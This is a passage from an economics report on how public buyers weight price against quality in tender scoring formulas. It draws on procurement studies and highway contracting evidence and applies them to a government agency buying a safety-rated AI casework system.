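Some buyers divide each offer's price by its quality mark, instead of giving marks for price, and choose the lowest price per unit of quality. The table below applies this rule to the same offers as before. The quality mark is the average of safety and capability, weighted in the proportions shown.

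| Formula | 20 / 40 / 40 | 20 / 60 / 20 | 50 / 30 / 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | C | B | A |
| Linear, €15m ceiling | B | B | A |
| Range | C | B | B |
| Price per unit of quality | C | C | C |

Different formulas can also produce different winners on real offers. Stilger, Siderius and Van Raaij (2017), in *A Comparative Study of Formulas for Choosing the Economically Most Advantageous Tender*, collected 38 formulas and applied 27 of them to 382 tenders that public bodies held in 2011 and 2012. Depending on the pair, two formulas gave the same winner in 62% to 100% of the tenders. These figures come from rescoring old offers. Suppliers might have made different offers under a different formula, so the true effect of changing the formula could be larger or smaller.

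**The ratio formula** makes the same improvement worth more to a supplier with a higher price. With weights of 20/40/40, one more safety mark is worth about €83,000 to B, which charges €10m, and about €120,000 to A, which charges €12m. Stilger and colleagues illustrate this with a tender for office printers that gives price a weight of 70% and each of three quality criteria 10%. Bids would tie at €180,000 with no criteria met, €210,000 with one, €252,000 with two and €315,000 with all three. Meeting a first criterion is therefore worth €30,000, a second €42,000 and a third €63,000, although all three have the same weight.

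This seems a poor way to buy safety, since the cheap supplier may have the most room to improve. Suppliers also cannot work out the value of a mark in advance, because it depends on the lowest price, which the agency reveals only after the deadline, if at all.

The ratio formula can also give price almost no influence when quality is weighted heavily. Under weights of 50/30/20, A could have raised its price to the full €15m and still beaten B by 75.5 points to 73. When Stilger and colleagues set the quality weight at 80% and multiplied each winner's price by 50, about 10% of the winners still won under this formula. An agency that gives safety a heavy weight therefore needs a firm price ceiling.

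The range formula gives price a lot of influence when offers are close in price. In the example, the prices are €6m apart, so each safety mark is worth €30,000 under weights of 20/40/40. If they were only €500,000 apart, each mark would be worth €2,500. In one of the real tenders, the better offer had a quality mark of 75% and cost 4% more than the worse one, which had a mark of 29%. Under the range formula, the worse offer wins once price has a weight of about 32%. Under the ratio formula, price would need a weight of more than 92%. Suppliers that expect similar prices would therefore have little reason to spend money on safety under a range formula.

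**Price per unit of quality** is common in public works. *Beyond Quasilinearity* (Hanazono, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2024) reports that several US state transport departments and most public contracts in Japan use an equivalent rule. In its basic form, the rule has no price weight to adjust. In the example, C wins however the agency divides quality between safety and capability, because it charges half as much as A and has more than half of A's marks on both criteria. C beats B in the same way.

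A more flexible version, called log-linear, raises the quality mark to a power, so the buyer can choose how much quality matters. Andreyanov estimated suppliers' costs from their bids and simulated how they would bid under the log-linear and linear formulas. For every log-linear rule, some linear rule gave the buyer both higher average quality and a larger average discount. Switching to a log-linear rule with the same average quality would have cost buyers between 0.4% and 4% in discounts.

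The simulations treat quality as fixed and assume that buyers care only about averages. Andreyanov notes that the log-linear rule might be better for a risk-averse buyer. An agency buying AI is probably risk-averse, but it can exclude unacceptable systems more directly with an entry condition.

Scoring rules also differ in how much a seller must know to bid well. *Scoring Auctions with Coarse Beliefs* (Feffer, 2024) models two sellers that can learn only limited facts about their industry, such as averages. Under some rules, a seller needs only two such facts to choose its best bid, while under others it needs the full distribution of its rival's possible costs. A complicated rule may therefore favour suppliers that can afford to research the market, which is a drawback if the agency wants offers from smaller AI firms.

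For the casework system, the linear formula looks like the best choice, because suppliers can calculate what a safety improvement is worth before they pay for it, and the value is the same for all of them. But the agency has to research prices well enough to set a sensible ceiling, which it would not need to do with a relative formula.

### When disqualifying one supplier changes the order of the others

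Relative formulas have another weakness, called rank reversal. Suppose that the agency uses the ratio formula with weights of 40% for safety, 20% for capability and 40% for price. C comes first, but the agency then discovers that its system fails an entry condition and disqualifies it. The new winner depends on whether C's price still sets the reference for the other two:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
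| All three offers | 71 | 69 | 74 |
| C disqualified, its price still the reference | 71 | 69 | – |
| C disqualified, marks recalculated | 84.3 | 85 | – |

A leads B by 6 points on safety and capability combined. When C's €6m is the reference price, B's lower price gains it only 4 points on A, so A stays ahead of B. When B's €10m becomes the reference, the same price difference gains B 6.7 points and B wins, although neither A nor B has changed its bid.

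This happened in a Dutch municipality's tender described by Stilger and colleagues. The municipality rejected the winning supplier because its product lacked a promised feature. When the municipality recalculated the scores, the supplier that had come third beat the one that had come second. The original runner-up sued and lost, first in the lower court and then on appeal, because all the suppliers had known the formula. The court did find that the municipality should have explained more clearly what it would do if it had to exclude a supplier.

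Removing one offer rarely changes how the others rank. In 315 tenders with at least three offers, removing the winner changed the order of the next two in 1.9% of cases under the ratio formula and in up to about 10% under other relative formulas. Removing a losing offer changed the winner in fewer than 0.1% of cases under the ratio formula and in up to 5.4% under the others.

Those figures assume that nobody is trying to cause a reversal. Under the ratio formula, a very low price shrinks the differences between everyone else's price marks, which helps expensive suppliers. Supplier A could ask a friendly firm to submit a cheap offer of such poor quality that it would certainly lose. An absolute formula prevents this. An agency that uses a relative formula should at least state in the tender notice whether it will recalculate.

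AI tenders may face the problem more often than most, because a buyer may want to run its most expensive safety tests only on the leading system. If that system fails, the buyer has to decide who comes next. It could avoid that decision by running every pass-or-fail test before it calculates any price marks.

### Evidence on changing the weights

A laboratory experiment can separate the effect of weights on who wins from their effect on quality. In *Scoring Rules in Experimental Procurement* (Albano, Cipollone and colleagues, 2018), 90 students at LUISS, a university in Rome, bid for imaginary contracts in groups of five. In each of 11 rounds, the experimenters assigned every student a different quality level, and higher quality cost more to deliver. The students chose only how large a discount to offer. Price had a weight of one third in some groups and two thirds in the others.

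The most efficient bidder is the one that could reach the highest score without making a loss. It won 95% of the auctions when price had a weight of one third, but only 43% when its weight was two thirds.

This happened because the heavier price weight made the bidders more evenly matched. High quality earned more points but left less room for a discount, and the two effects nearly cancelled out over much of the range. A small bidding mistake could then change the winner. Students bid closer to the theoretical optimum when price mattered more, since mistakes lost them more points, but this made up for only part of the difference.

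The gap between 95% and 43% probably overstates the harm, because the second most efficient bidder won another 42% of the auctions in the price-heavy groups, and its best possible score was often nearly as good. Which bidder counts as most efficient also depends on the scoring rule. With the lighter price weight, it was always the bidder with the highest quality, while with the heavier weight it was usually one with fairly low quality. The experiment suggests that a rule selects the most efficient bidder less reliably when suppliers' best possible scores under it are close together. It doesn't show which weight a buyer should choose, and the students' costs followed a single invented formula.

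The Russian tenders are evidence from real contracts. Buyers gave price a weight of either 80% or 55%, and quality the rest. Quality mostly meant experience, qualified staff or past contracts, which a firm can't change quickly, so these tenders are also better evidence about selection than about investment. In the table, the number before each arrow is for tenders with the 80% price weight, and the number after is for those with 55%.

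| Type of contract | Winner's discount below the ceiling | Winner's quality mark | Average bidder's quality mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 31% → 20% | 80 → 88 | 66 → 73 |
| Research | 33% → 17% | 74 → 85 | 62 → 65 |
| Legal services | 52% → 17% | 83 → 95 | 75 → 59 |
| Technical design | 36% → 21% | 74 → 88 | 60 → 66 |
| Security | 20% → 13% | 85 → 77 | 74 → 56 |

Buyers that gave quality more weight got smaller discounts in all five groups and better winners in four. The exception was security, where the bidders in those tenders were much weaker on average. But the winner's lead over the average bidder was larger in every group when quality had more weight, and in security it roughly doubled.

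One would expect this pattern if the weights worked, but Andreyanov did not set out to measure their causal effect. Buyers chose the weights themselves, and those who chose 55% may have been buying different services. Some groups are also small, with only 31 security tenders and 55 legal ones at the lower price weight.

The best evidence on what happens after the award comes from the Netherlands. UWV, the agency that pays unemployment and disability benefits, hired private firms to help claimants find work. It scored their offers on price and three measures of quality: how many people the firm promised to place in jobs, its past results, and a written plan of its methods. UWV changed the weights over time while the groups of claimants stayed broadly the same, so Koning, Kamp and Van de Meerendonk (2013), in *De prijs van kwaliteit bij aanbesteding*, could compare changes in weights with changes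 in results for each group. They used 6,018 bids by 218 firms in 843 tenders between 2003 and 2007.

They estimated the effect of moving 10 percentage points of weight from price to each measure of quality:

| Weight moved from price to | Average bid | Winner's price | Share of claimants placed in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised placements | +13% | +8% | No clear effect |
| Past results | +7% | +8% | +3.3 percentage points, for firms with a record |
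| Written plan | +16% | +16% | +3.1 percentage points |

Firms placed 37% of claimants on average, so a 3-percentage-point increase is substantial. Koning and Van de Meerendonk (2014), in *The impact of scoring weights on price and quality outcomes*, also found that bids rose with the weight on quality and that only rewarding past results and the written plan improved placements. Rewarding promises raised prices but had no measurable benefit, probably because UWV did not hold firms to them. This is another reason for the casework agency to make promised monitoring binding.

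The weights did little to change which kinds of firms won. The estimates for established firms were similar when the researchers compared each firm only with itself over time, so most of the improvement came from the same firms behaving differently. Koning, Kamp and Van de Meerendonk offer two explanations: UWV may already have been choosing the best firms, or its tenders may not have selected them well. A job-placement firm can assign better advisers as soon as it has a reason to. An AI supplier can do the same with monitoring staff, but it can't retrain a model as easily, so the Dutch result probably applies better to the service around an AI system than to the model itself.

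The cost of the improvement is less clear. By the 2013 estimates, giving more weight to past results paid for itself if each placement saved about €9,000 in benefits, while giving more weight to the written plan required a saving of about €20,000. The average benefit cost UWV about €19,000 a year, so the weight on past results was clearly worthwhile and the weight on the plan roughly broke even. But *Vijf vragen en antwoorden over aanbesteding en contractering van re-integratie* (Koning, 2019) summarises the research as showing that a lower weight on price led to higher bids but not to higher prices for the winners. If that is right, UWV got better results for almost no extra money.

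## Setting the weight when only the winner pays for safety work

If the casework agency values one more safety mark at €60,000 and cares only about its own budget, it can often do slightly better by making each mark worth less than €60,000 than by matching that value exactly. If it also cares about harm to people outside the contract, it may have to make each mark worth more than €60,000.

### How a supplier chooses its safety level

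The standard model is from economist Yeon-Koo Che's *Design Competition Through Multidimensional Auctions* (1993). In this model, only the winner pays for quality, so it fits spending on monitoring staff and incident response better than spending on training AI systems. The buyer in the model can check quality and write it into the contract. Each supplier knows its own cost of quality, while the buyer and the other suppliers know only how likely each possible cost is.

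The buyer publishes a rule of this form:

score = s(q) − p

Here q is the quality offered, p is the price and s(q) is the reward for quality, in euros. The linear price formula is equivalent to this rule, with s(q) rising by a fixed sum for every mark, but the ratio formula is not.

Suppose a supplier has decided to aim for a score of S. It can charge p = s(q) − S, so if it wins, its profit is

profit = s(q) − S − cost of q

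S is already fixed, so the supplier should choose the q that maximises s(q) minus its cost. Two suppliers with the same costs will therefore offer the same quality, even if one badly wants the contract and the other is holding out for a large profit. For example, if a mark is worth €60,000 in the score and costs €50,000 to provide, a supplier can add the mark and raise its price by €60,000. Its score stays the same and its profit rises by €10,000.

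The supplier then chooses S by weighing its chance of winning against its profit if it wins. The number of rivals matters only at this step. With ten rivals instead of one, the supplier cuts its price but offers the same safety. The winner may be safer on average, because the best of eleven suppliers is likely to be better than the best of two, but no supplier has raised its safety level. *Scoring and Favoritism in Optimal Procurement Design* (Andreyanov, Krasikov and Suzdaltsev, 2024) shows that this changes once suppliers pay some of the cost up front.

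### Why a buyer might offer less than safety is worth

Let q be the number of safety marks above 50. The buyer values q at vq, and q costs a supplier θq²/2, where θ is lower for suppliers that are better at safety and is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 2. Money is in units of €1,500, so v = 40 means that the buyer values each mark at €60,000. In these units, suppliers X and Y from the earlier example have θ = 1 and θ = 2, but for now every supplier has the same basic cost of delivering a system with 50 marks.

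Under a truthful rule, the reward equals the buyer's real valuation, so s(q) = vq. A supplier adds marks until the next one costs as much as it earns. The next mark costs θq, so the supplier stops at

q = v/θ

This gives 90 safety marks for a supplier with θ = 1 and 70 for one with θ = 2. These levels maximize the combined value to the buyer and the supplier.

But the buyer doesn't receive all of that value. A supplier keeps an information rent, the profit it can earn because the buyer doesn't know its true costs. A supplier with θ = 1.4 could copy the offer of one with θ = 1.5 and deliver the same quality for 0.1 × q²/2 less, so it will make a better offer only if that is at least as profitable. Under the truthful rule, the supplier with θ = 1.5 offers 26.7 marks above 50, and copying it would save about €53,000. If the rule led that supplier to offer only 20, copying it would save €30,000.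 Buying less safety from suppliers with higher costs therefore reduces the profit of all the suppliers with lower costs.

The buyer's best level of q for each θ balances two effects:

- Lowering q by one mark loses v − θq, the value of the mark minus its cost, whenever a supplier with that θ wins.
- It also lowers the rent of every supplier with a smaller θ by q. Those suppliers are a fraction θ − 1 of the total.

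The buyer should stop lowering q when the two are equal:

v − θq = (θ − 1)q, so q = v/(2θ − 1)

Strictly, both sides should be multiplied by the chance that a supplier with that θ wins. That chance cancels out, so the best q doesn't depend on the number of rivals.

The buyer can't set q directly because it doesn't know θ, but it can choose a reward that leads each supplier to the right level. A supplier stops where the reward for the next mark equals θq. Rearranging the formula for q gives θ = (v + q)/(2q), so the reward for the next mark has to be

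(v + q)/2

For the casework agency, this works out as follows:

| Supplier's θ | Safety marks, truthful rule | Safety marks, agency's optimum | Reward for the last mark at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | €60,000 |
| 1.25 | 82 | 76.7 | €50,000 |
| 1.5 | 76.7 | 70 | €45,000 |
| 2 | 70 | 63.3 | €40,000 |

The best supplier still gets the full €60,000 for its last mark, because there is no better supplier whose rent the agency could reduce. All the others get less and offer less safety.

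With two bidders, this rule lowers the winner's average safety from about 81 marks to 76. The agency loses safety that it values at about €299,000 but pays about €340,000 less, so it gains about €41,000. This gain is small for a contract worth around €9m, and more competition reduces it further, to about €19,000 with five bidders.

An ordinary weight rewards every mark equally, so it can't reproduce this rule exactly. With two bidders, the best constant reward is about €50,000, which captures roughly four fifths of the gain. In the tender with weights of 20% for safety, 30% for capability and 50% for price, the agency could set this reward by lowering safety to 17.5% and raising price to 52.5%, though this would also make capability slightly less valuable. With five bidders, the best constant reward is about €53,500, so the number of bidders does matter when the agency can only use an ordinary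 weight.

The agency would gain about €82,000 by attracting a third bidder under the truthful rule, twice as much as by perfecting the rule for two bidders. An agency with limited time should probably use it to find another credible supplier.

### Keeping to a rule that undervalues safety

The lower reward saves money only if the agency keeps to it after the award. Suppose the winner has θ = 1.5 and has offered 70 safety marks. One more mark would cost it €45,000, and the agency values that mark at €60,000. Both would gain from changing the contract so that the agency pays €52,000 for the extra mark.

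Suppliers that expect such a deal can offer little safety in their bids, knowing that the agency will buy more later at a better price. The agency then ends up with roughly the safety it would have bought under a truthful rule and loses the saving. An agency that can't resist improving the contract afterwards might as well publish its true valuation at the start.

Even a public agency bound by its call for tenders will find it hard to avoid every later change to an AI contract. Over several years, the supplier will replace the underlying model and the agency will add new tasks, and each change is an opportunity to renegotiate safety. If the contract lets the winner sell extra safety marks after the award, as in the highway schemes described earlier, the agency has to buy those at the lower published rate too.

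### When suppliers differ in more than one way

In Che's model, suppliers differ only in how much quality costs them. Real suppliers also differ in their basic costs. In the earlier example, Y's basic cost was €200,000 lower than X's, but X could improve safety at half Y's cost. The next table shows what happens as the agency lowers the reward for each mark while everything else stays the same.

| Reward per safety mark | Winner | Safety marks | Price | Price minus €60,000 per mark above 50 |
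|---|---|---|---|---|
| €60,000 | X | 90 | €10.60m | €8.20m |
| €50,000 | X | 83.3 | €10.05m | €8.05m |
| €40,000 | X | 76.7 | €9.60m | €8.00m |
| €30,000 | Y | 60 | €9.00m | €8.40m |

Cutting the reward to €40,000 leaves the agency €200,000 better off. But somewhere below €35,000, the contract goes to Y and the agency does worse than under the truthful rule. The agency would have to know both suppliers' costs to find the best reward and avoid reaching that point.

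*Procurement when price and quality matter* (Asker and Cantillon, 2010) studies the general version of this problem. In its model, each supplier has a fixed cost and a marginal cost of quality (the cost of each extra unit). Each cost can be high or low, so there are four types of supplier. The paper works out the best possible buying procedure and compares it with simpler ones.

Several of Che's results no longer hold. The best procedure depends on the number of suppliers, and a simple auction usually cannot carry it out. The buyer can reduce rents by changing who wins as well as how much quality each supplier provides, so it sometimes favours a supplier with a low fixed cost over one that is better at providing quality, even when the latter would create more value. Under the best procedure, suppliers with a low marginal cost usually provide the efficient amount of quality and those with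 a high marginal cost provide less, so there is no systematic bias against quality.

When a low fixed cost matters more than a low marginal cost, the buyer should sometimes even ask for more quality than is efficient. A supplier with a low fixed cost may pose as one with a high fixed cost but a low marginal cost of quality. Asking for extra quality in the contract meant for the second type makes that contract less attractive to the first.

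The buyer loses fairly little by using a scoring auction instead of the best procedure. In Asker and Cantillon's simulations with two suppliers, the best scoring rule captured, on average, more than two thirds of what the best procedure earns the buyer over a truthful auction. The share fell below 20% in the worst cases, where suppliers with low fixed costs tended to have high marginal costs, as X and Y do. Bargaining with suppliers one at a time was much worse, and often worse than a truthful auction.

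A buyer rarely knows enough to find the best scoring rule, so a simple rule that valued quality at 95% of its true worth was also tested. When this rule changed the winner, it captured about 60% of the available gain. When the winner stayed the same, it sometimes did better than scoring quality at its true worth and sometimes worse. Even a small cut may therefore not help, so an agency that knows little about its suppliers' costs has good reason to start from its true valuation.

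### Harm to people outside the contract

All of this assumes the agency bears all the harm from poor safety, but when the casework system wrongly rejects a claim, most of the harm falls on the applicant. Suppose one safety mark means 50 fewer serious errors over the contract, and each error costs an applicant €300 in lost time and late payments. The mark is then worth an additional €15,000 to applicants, which brings its total value to €75,000.

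How much the agency should offer depends on whose gains and losses it counts:

- If it counts only its own budget and its own benefit from safety, the rewards in the first table still apply, from €40,000 to €60,000 for the last mark.
- If it also counts applicants' losses but gives no weight to suppliers' profits, the same formula applies with a value of €75,000. The reward then runs from €50,000 to €75,000.
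- If it counts suppliers' profits as well, it has no reason to reduce their rents, because a higher price only moves money from taxpayers to suppliers. It should offer the full €75,000.

A government might take the last view of domestic suppliers but be less willing to pay rents to foreign ones. It may also count a euro of public spending as costing more than a euro, because taxes discourage work and investment.

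The argument for rewarding safety at less than its total value therefore still holds in the second case, but the reward can be higher than what safety is worth to the agency itself. If each mark prevented more than €30,000 of harm to others, even the lowest reward in that case would be above €60,000.

In this example, information rents also never justify a discount of more than a third, and the discount would stay below half even if θ ranged from 1 to 100 with every value equally likely. The adjustment for outside harm has no such limit, and it can be large. For example, a casework error might take up an hour of the agency's staff time and leave an applicant without income for a month. If the agency can estimate either the information rents or the outside harm, but not both, it should estimate the harm.

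### What highway tenders achieved

Road works have the same structure, because drivers suffer the delays while the highway authority pays the contractor. Bajari and Lewis (2009) give a hypothetical example in *Procurement Contracting with Time Incentives*, a working paper on California. If works on US 101 in Silicon Valley delayed 175,000 commuters by half an hour each way, the cost would be $1.75m a day, valuing their time at $10 an hour. California's ordinary contracts went to the lowest bidder, with a deadline set by the state's engineers, and the penalty for finishing late was at most $40,000 a day.

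California awarded some larger contracts on price plus time instead, using the A+B bidding described earlier. The user cost that each day adds to a bid works like a tax on slow construction. If it equals the full cost to drivers, the contractor chooses the schedule that is best overall.

The contract has to penalize the winner enough for breaking the promises in its bid. In some of its first contracts of this kind, California set the penalty for each late day below the user cost. Contractors bid to finish in a single day, because promising to save a day was worth more in the score than breaking the promise would cost. California later made the penalty equal to the user cost. For the casework agency, the refund of €60,000 for each lost safety mark would likewise match the penalty to what the promise was worth in the score.

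In *Procurement Contracting With Time Incentives*, Lewis and Bajari (2011) compared price-plus-time contracts with similar ordinary ones that California awarded between 2003 and 2008. Scoring made completion 30% to 40% faster, and drivers gained more than the state paid in higher prices. According to the working paper, winning contractors promised to finish in about 60% of the time that the state's engineers had estimated, which was worth an average of $6.4m per contract to drivers. It also reports that scoring raised winning bids by about $1.5m, on contracts that averaged $23m.

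The estimate of drivers' gains is fairly cautious, because it assumes that traffic slows from 55 to 35 miles an hour for at most five miles, a delay of no more than about three minutes. The estimate of the added cost is less certain, because California used the scored design for long, expensive projects on busy roads rather than choosing contracts at random. The researchers knew most of the rules behind that choice and could adjust for project size, traffic and type of work, so a large error seems unlikely. But drivers would gain less from faster work on a quiet road.

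Only part of the extra $1.5m seems to have paid for faster work, which Bajari and Lewis estimated cost about $474,000 per contract. They suggest the rest may reflect higher profit margins or compensation for risk. Contractors that could work fast also tended to be cheap, which gave them a larger advantage when time counted in the score. This looks a lot like an information rent, and a highway authority that cared only about its budget would want to reduce it. Drivers still gained more than four dollars for every extra dollar the state paid.

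### A low weight on many contracts

California set its user cost far below the harm to drivers. Bajari and Lewis estimate that it averaged about $15,000 a day, while the harm was about $51,000 a day. State policy was to make the two equal, but the San Francisco Bay district, which used the design most, based the user cost on its standard formula for late penalties. Bajari and Lewis also suggest that officials may have wanted to keep time from counting too much relative to price.

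They simulated what would have happened if the state had scored every contract on completion time. In the published paper, setting the user cost equal to the harm would have produced gains worth nearly 22% of the total contract value, or $1.14 billion. The working paper also tested a cheaper policy that set the user cost at only 10% of the harm and achieved roughly four fifths of the gain from the full user cost.

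| | Full user cost | 10% of the full user cost |
|---|---|---|
| Completion time, compared with the engineers' estimate | 64% | 76% |
| Average cost of speeding up, per contract | $372,000 | $44,000 |

The low user cost works so well because a contractor can save the first days cheaply by cutting slack from its schedule. Saving more days requires bigger crews, more equipment and rush orders. In the simulations, the total cost of speeding up was lower than under the state's actual policy, which put strong incentives on a few large contracts. The simulations are based on only 79 scored contracts, and they extend to smaller projects on which California had hardly ever used the design.

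Evidence from Minnesota supports this, although it concerns charges in the contract rather than the tender score. *Moral Hazard, Incentive Contracts and Risk* (Lewis and Bajari, 2011) estimated that a deadline with late penalties gained society about $26,000 on a $1.2m contract, and that charging the contractor 10% of the cost of traffic delays for every day of work would have gained $267,000. The charge would have added little risk, as the standard deviation of contractors' payments would have been about $12,000.

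If AI safety has a similar cost curve, a government would do better to put a modest safety weight in all its AI tenders than a heavy one in a few. Some safety work probably does follow this curve, since a supplier can turn on logging and fix known weaknesses cheaply, while having a person review every action is expensive. But nobody has measured the curve for AI suppliers, and a low weight would do little if the most important safety work is expensive from the start.

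### When the work does not go to plan

Bajari and Lewis assumed in their simulations that contractors would finish when they had promised to, as they almost always did in the early data. But Gao, Zhang and Zhao later extended the California data to 2018 in *Uncertainty in Procurement Contracting with Time Incentives*, and found that of 205 completed price-plus-time contracts, 30% finished on time, 24% early and 46% late.

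The state's engineers had allowed an average of 318 days for these projects. The winners promised 231 and took 267, so they delivered a little under 60% of the time saving they promised. This suggests that a buyer shouldn't assume it will get the quality promised in a winning bid. The shortfall doesn't directly contradict the earlier estimate of 30% to 40%, because that estimate compares scored contracts with ordinary ones, which can also run late.

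Contractors miss their dates partly because they respond to events. When materials arrive late or equipment fails, a contractor weighs the cost of catching up against the penalty for being late. In this sample, the penalty averaged about $13,600 a day and the bonus for finishing early about $7,200, while drivers lost about $52,000 a day. Contractors therefore had too little reason to catch up after a setback, and even less to get ahead when the work went well.

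To get the best decision in every case, the bonus for an early day and the penalty for a late one must both equal the harm to drivers. California set the bonus below the penalty, so at least one of them was wrong, and higher penalties alone would not solve the problem.

Gao and colleagues compared this design with lane rental, under which the lowest price wins and the contractor pays a fixed fee for every day it occupies the road. Because there is no promised date, the contractor has the same reason to save a day at any point in the project. They estimated that lane rental, with a fee equal to the harm to drivers, would reduce the combined cost of construction and delay by 43%, although construction itself would cost more.

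The size of that estimate is doubtful. The simulated fee is about four times the actual late penalty, so much of the improvement probably comes from the higher fee rather than from dropping the promised date. The estimate also implies that delays cost drivers almost $79m per contract under the current design, but multiplying the average daily harm by the average number of days gives about $14m.

The casework agency could copy lane rental by charging the supplier for every serious error during the contract, instead of giving marks for a promised error rate. The supplier would then have a reason to prevent the next error whether it was ahead of its target or behind. But while a highway authority can easily see whether a lane is closed, the casework agency would have to find the errors itself, because a supplier that pays for each error has a reason not to report any.

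## Setting the weight when suppliers invest before they bid

A bidder can hire extra reviewers after it wins, but the developer has to finish any safety training earlier, because the casework agency tests the underlying model before the award.

### Why most model safety is an up-front cost

A developer usually trains one general model for all its customers, and decides how much to spend on the model's safety before most tenders for it appear. Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, treat spending on alignment, resistance to attack and data curation as sunk, because a developer can't recover it even if a regulator rejects the model. Kovenock and Lu (2020), in *All Pay Quality-Bids in Score Procurement Auctions*, mention similar costs in defence contracts, architectural designs and public construction projects with a design component.

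If a safer model costs more per use, a bidder that rents its model from another company pays the difference only after it wins. This is a winner-paid cost for the bidder, though the developer still had to pay for the training up front.

### How the chance of winning affects investment

In Che's model, a supplier's choice of quality doesn't depend on its chance of winning. Andreyanov and colleagues add an up-front cost, and the chance of winning then matters a great deal. Their supplier knows its own costs, chooses a level of quality, pays the up-front part and then names a price:

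expected profit = chance of winning × (price − winner-paid cost) − up-front cost

As before, the supplier can add a little quality and raise its price by the reward for it, s′(q), without changing its score. It receives the higher price and pays the extra winner-paid cost only if it wins, but it pays the extra up-front cost for certain. It should therefore keep adding quality until

s′(q) = winner-paid marginal cost + up-front marginal cost / chance of winning

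A supplier with a one-in-five chance needs a reward of €5 for every extra €1 it spends up front.

For example, take a larger tender that measures safety on a coarser scale, where each safety point is worth €2m in the score. Reaching a level of q points costs €0.1m × q², all of it up front, so the cost of going slightly further is €0.2m × q per point. A supplier stops where this equals €2m times its chance of winning. If it competes for several contracts with the same model, it adds up its chances:

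| Contracts | Chance of winning each | Expected wins | Safety points | Up-front cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 0.5 | 5 | €2.5m |
| 1 | 1 in 5 | 0.2 | 2 | €0.4m |
| 5 | 1 in 5 | 1 | 10 | €10m |

Suppliers have to recover these costs from the contracts they win. The supplier in the second row loses four times out of five, so it must add €2m to its price to break even on a €0.4m investment. Buyers therefore pay for the losers' safety work too.

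A bidder's chance of winning also depends on its offer, so advantages reinforce each other. Suppose two bidders have the same up-front cost of safety and differ only in their cost of delivering the service, which is equally likely to fall anywhere in some range. In equilibrium, the bidder with the lower delivery cost wins. A bidder a quarter of the way up the range has a 75% chance of winning and invests to 7.5 safety points, while one three quarters of the way up has a 25% chance and invests to 2.5. A buyer that saw only the safety marks might conclude that the first company was better at safety, even though the two differ only in delivery cost.

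### Adding bidders

Andreyanov and colleagues prove that when suppliers invest before they bid, a buyer should aim for lower quality from each type of supplier as the number of bidders rises. In the example, raising the number of bidders from two to five lowers the average bidder's safety from 5 points to 2. The winner's average safety falls only from 6.7 to 5.6, because the winner is usually a supplier that expected to win.

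A buyer could try to make up for this with a larger reward. To get 5 points from a supplier with a one-in-five chance, it would have to offer €5m a point for safety that it values at €2m. Andreyanov and colleagues show that a buyer concerned only with its own costs and benefits should never offer more than its valuation, and should usually offer less to limit information rents.

How much less depends on which costs differ most between suppliers. Adding bidders makes up-front costs more important, because each supplier divides them by a smaller chance of winning. As bidders join, the reward for quality should become steeper if suppliers differ more in their winner-paid costs than in their up-front costs, become flatter if they differ more in their up-front costs, and stay the same if they differ equally in both.

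In one version of the model, suppliers are spread evenly from those with almost no costs to those with high costs. Suppose a supplier whose winner-paid costs are 1% higher has up-front costs that are only 0.25% higher. If all the costs of quality were winner-paid, the buyer should offer 50% of what quality is worth to it. That share rises towards 80% as up-front costs make up more of the total. If instead up-front costs were 1% higher and winner-paid costs only 0.25% higher, the share would fall from 80% towards 50%. The buyer offers so much less than full value because the best suppliers in this version have almost no costs.

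For AI, the flatter reward seems more likely to be right. Companies pay fairly similar wages to the people who monitor a system, but an experienced safety team can probably improve a model much more cheaply than a new one can. This is a guess, so the buyer's true valuation is still a sensible starting point. That valuation is also the optimal reward when safety costs are all up front and the same for every supplier, and suppliers differ only in their delivery costs.

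### Whether up-front costs harm the buyer

Kovenock and Lu study two bidders and derive the same condition. Quality is always lower when suppliers pay for it up front than when only the winner pays, but the buyer can still gain because prices may fall by more than the lost quality is worth. In one numerical example, the buyer's payoff almost doubles. The buyer in that example gains only if the cost of quality rises nearly in proportion to quality, with an exponent below about 1.19, and would lose under the squared cost used above. The cost of safety work probably rises faster than that threshold, so up-front costs are more likely to leave a buyer of AI worse off.

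Buyers in design competitions sometimes pay the losers for their work. Kovenock and Lu find that when costs follow a power law, a buyer does worse if it reimburses the loser's quality costs in full. Suppliers then offer better quality, but the extra payments cost the buyer more than it gains. The result doesn't cover a small fixed payment that persuades another supplier to take part.

They also find that revealing quality before suppliers name their prices changes neither investment nor the buyer's average payoff. If that holds for AI tenders, the agency could test every system, publish the safety marks and then ask for prices. Suppliers then wouldn't have to guess how their systems would score.

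Choosing the lowest price per unit of quality works badly with up-front costs. Kovenock and Lu show that if the first improvements cost almost nothing, the rule may have no equilibrium in which suppliers follow the same strategy and those with lower costs get higher scores. A supplier would then have no stable way to work out how much to invest, which is another argument for the linear formula.

### One small buyer or many

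The five-contract row in the first table matters most for governments. Each contract offers the same €2m a point and one-in-five chance of winning as the single contract above it, but the supplier invests to 10 points instead of 2 because it pays for the model once and can use it in all five tenders. The buyers gain as well. If suppliers just break even on safety, a single buyer gets 2 points, which it values at €4m, and pays €2m more. Each of the five buyers gets 10 points, which it values at €20m, and pays €10m more.

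By the same arithmetic, the casework agency can do little alone. At €60,000 a mark, a developer with a one-in-four chance of winning expects to earn €15,000 from one more mark. If the training for that mark costs €3m, the developer needs 200 such tenders to justify it. For a single tender to justify the training, the agency would have to pay €12m a mark, out of a total budget of €15m.

Buyers don't need identical weights to achieve this. For each tender it expects to enter, a supplier can multiply its chance of winning by the value of a mark, then add up the results, so a large contract with a low weight on safety can matter as much as a small one with a high weight. But the same improvement has to earn marks in all of those tenders. If ten agencies use ten unrelated safety tests, a developer may have to do ten pieces of work, each of which earns marks in only one tender. The agencies also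 have to announce a common test before developers train their models, and keep it long enough for developers to recover their investment.

Using the same scoring rule in every tender can be a problem when the same few suppliers compete each time. The calculation assumes that each supplier has a reasonable chance of winning each contract. If one developer is clearly the safest and the contracts are otherwise alike, its rivals may give up on safety in all of them. This risk is smaller when contracts differ in their price and capability needs, because more suppliers then have a chance of winning at least one.

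### Favouring one supplier by design

When every bidder has to invest before the award, a buyer may do better by choosing one supplier in advance. That supplier is certain to get the contract, so it invests more, and nobody else spends money on a losing bid. But the buyer can no longer find out which supplier would have been cheapest.

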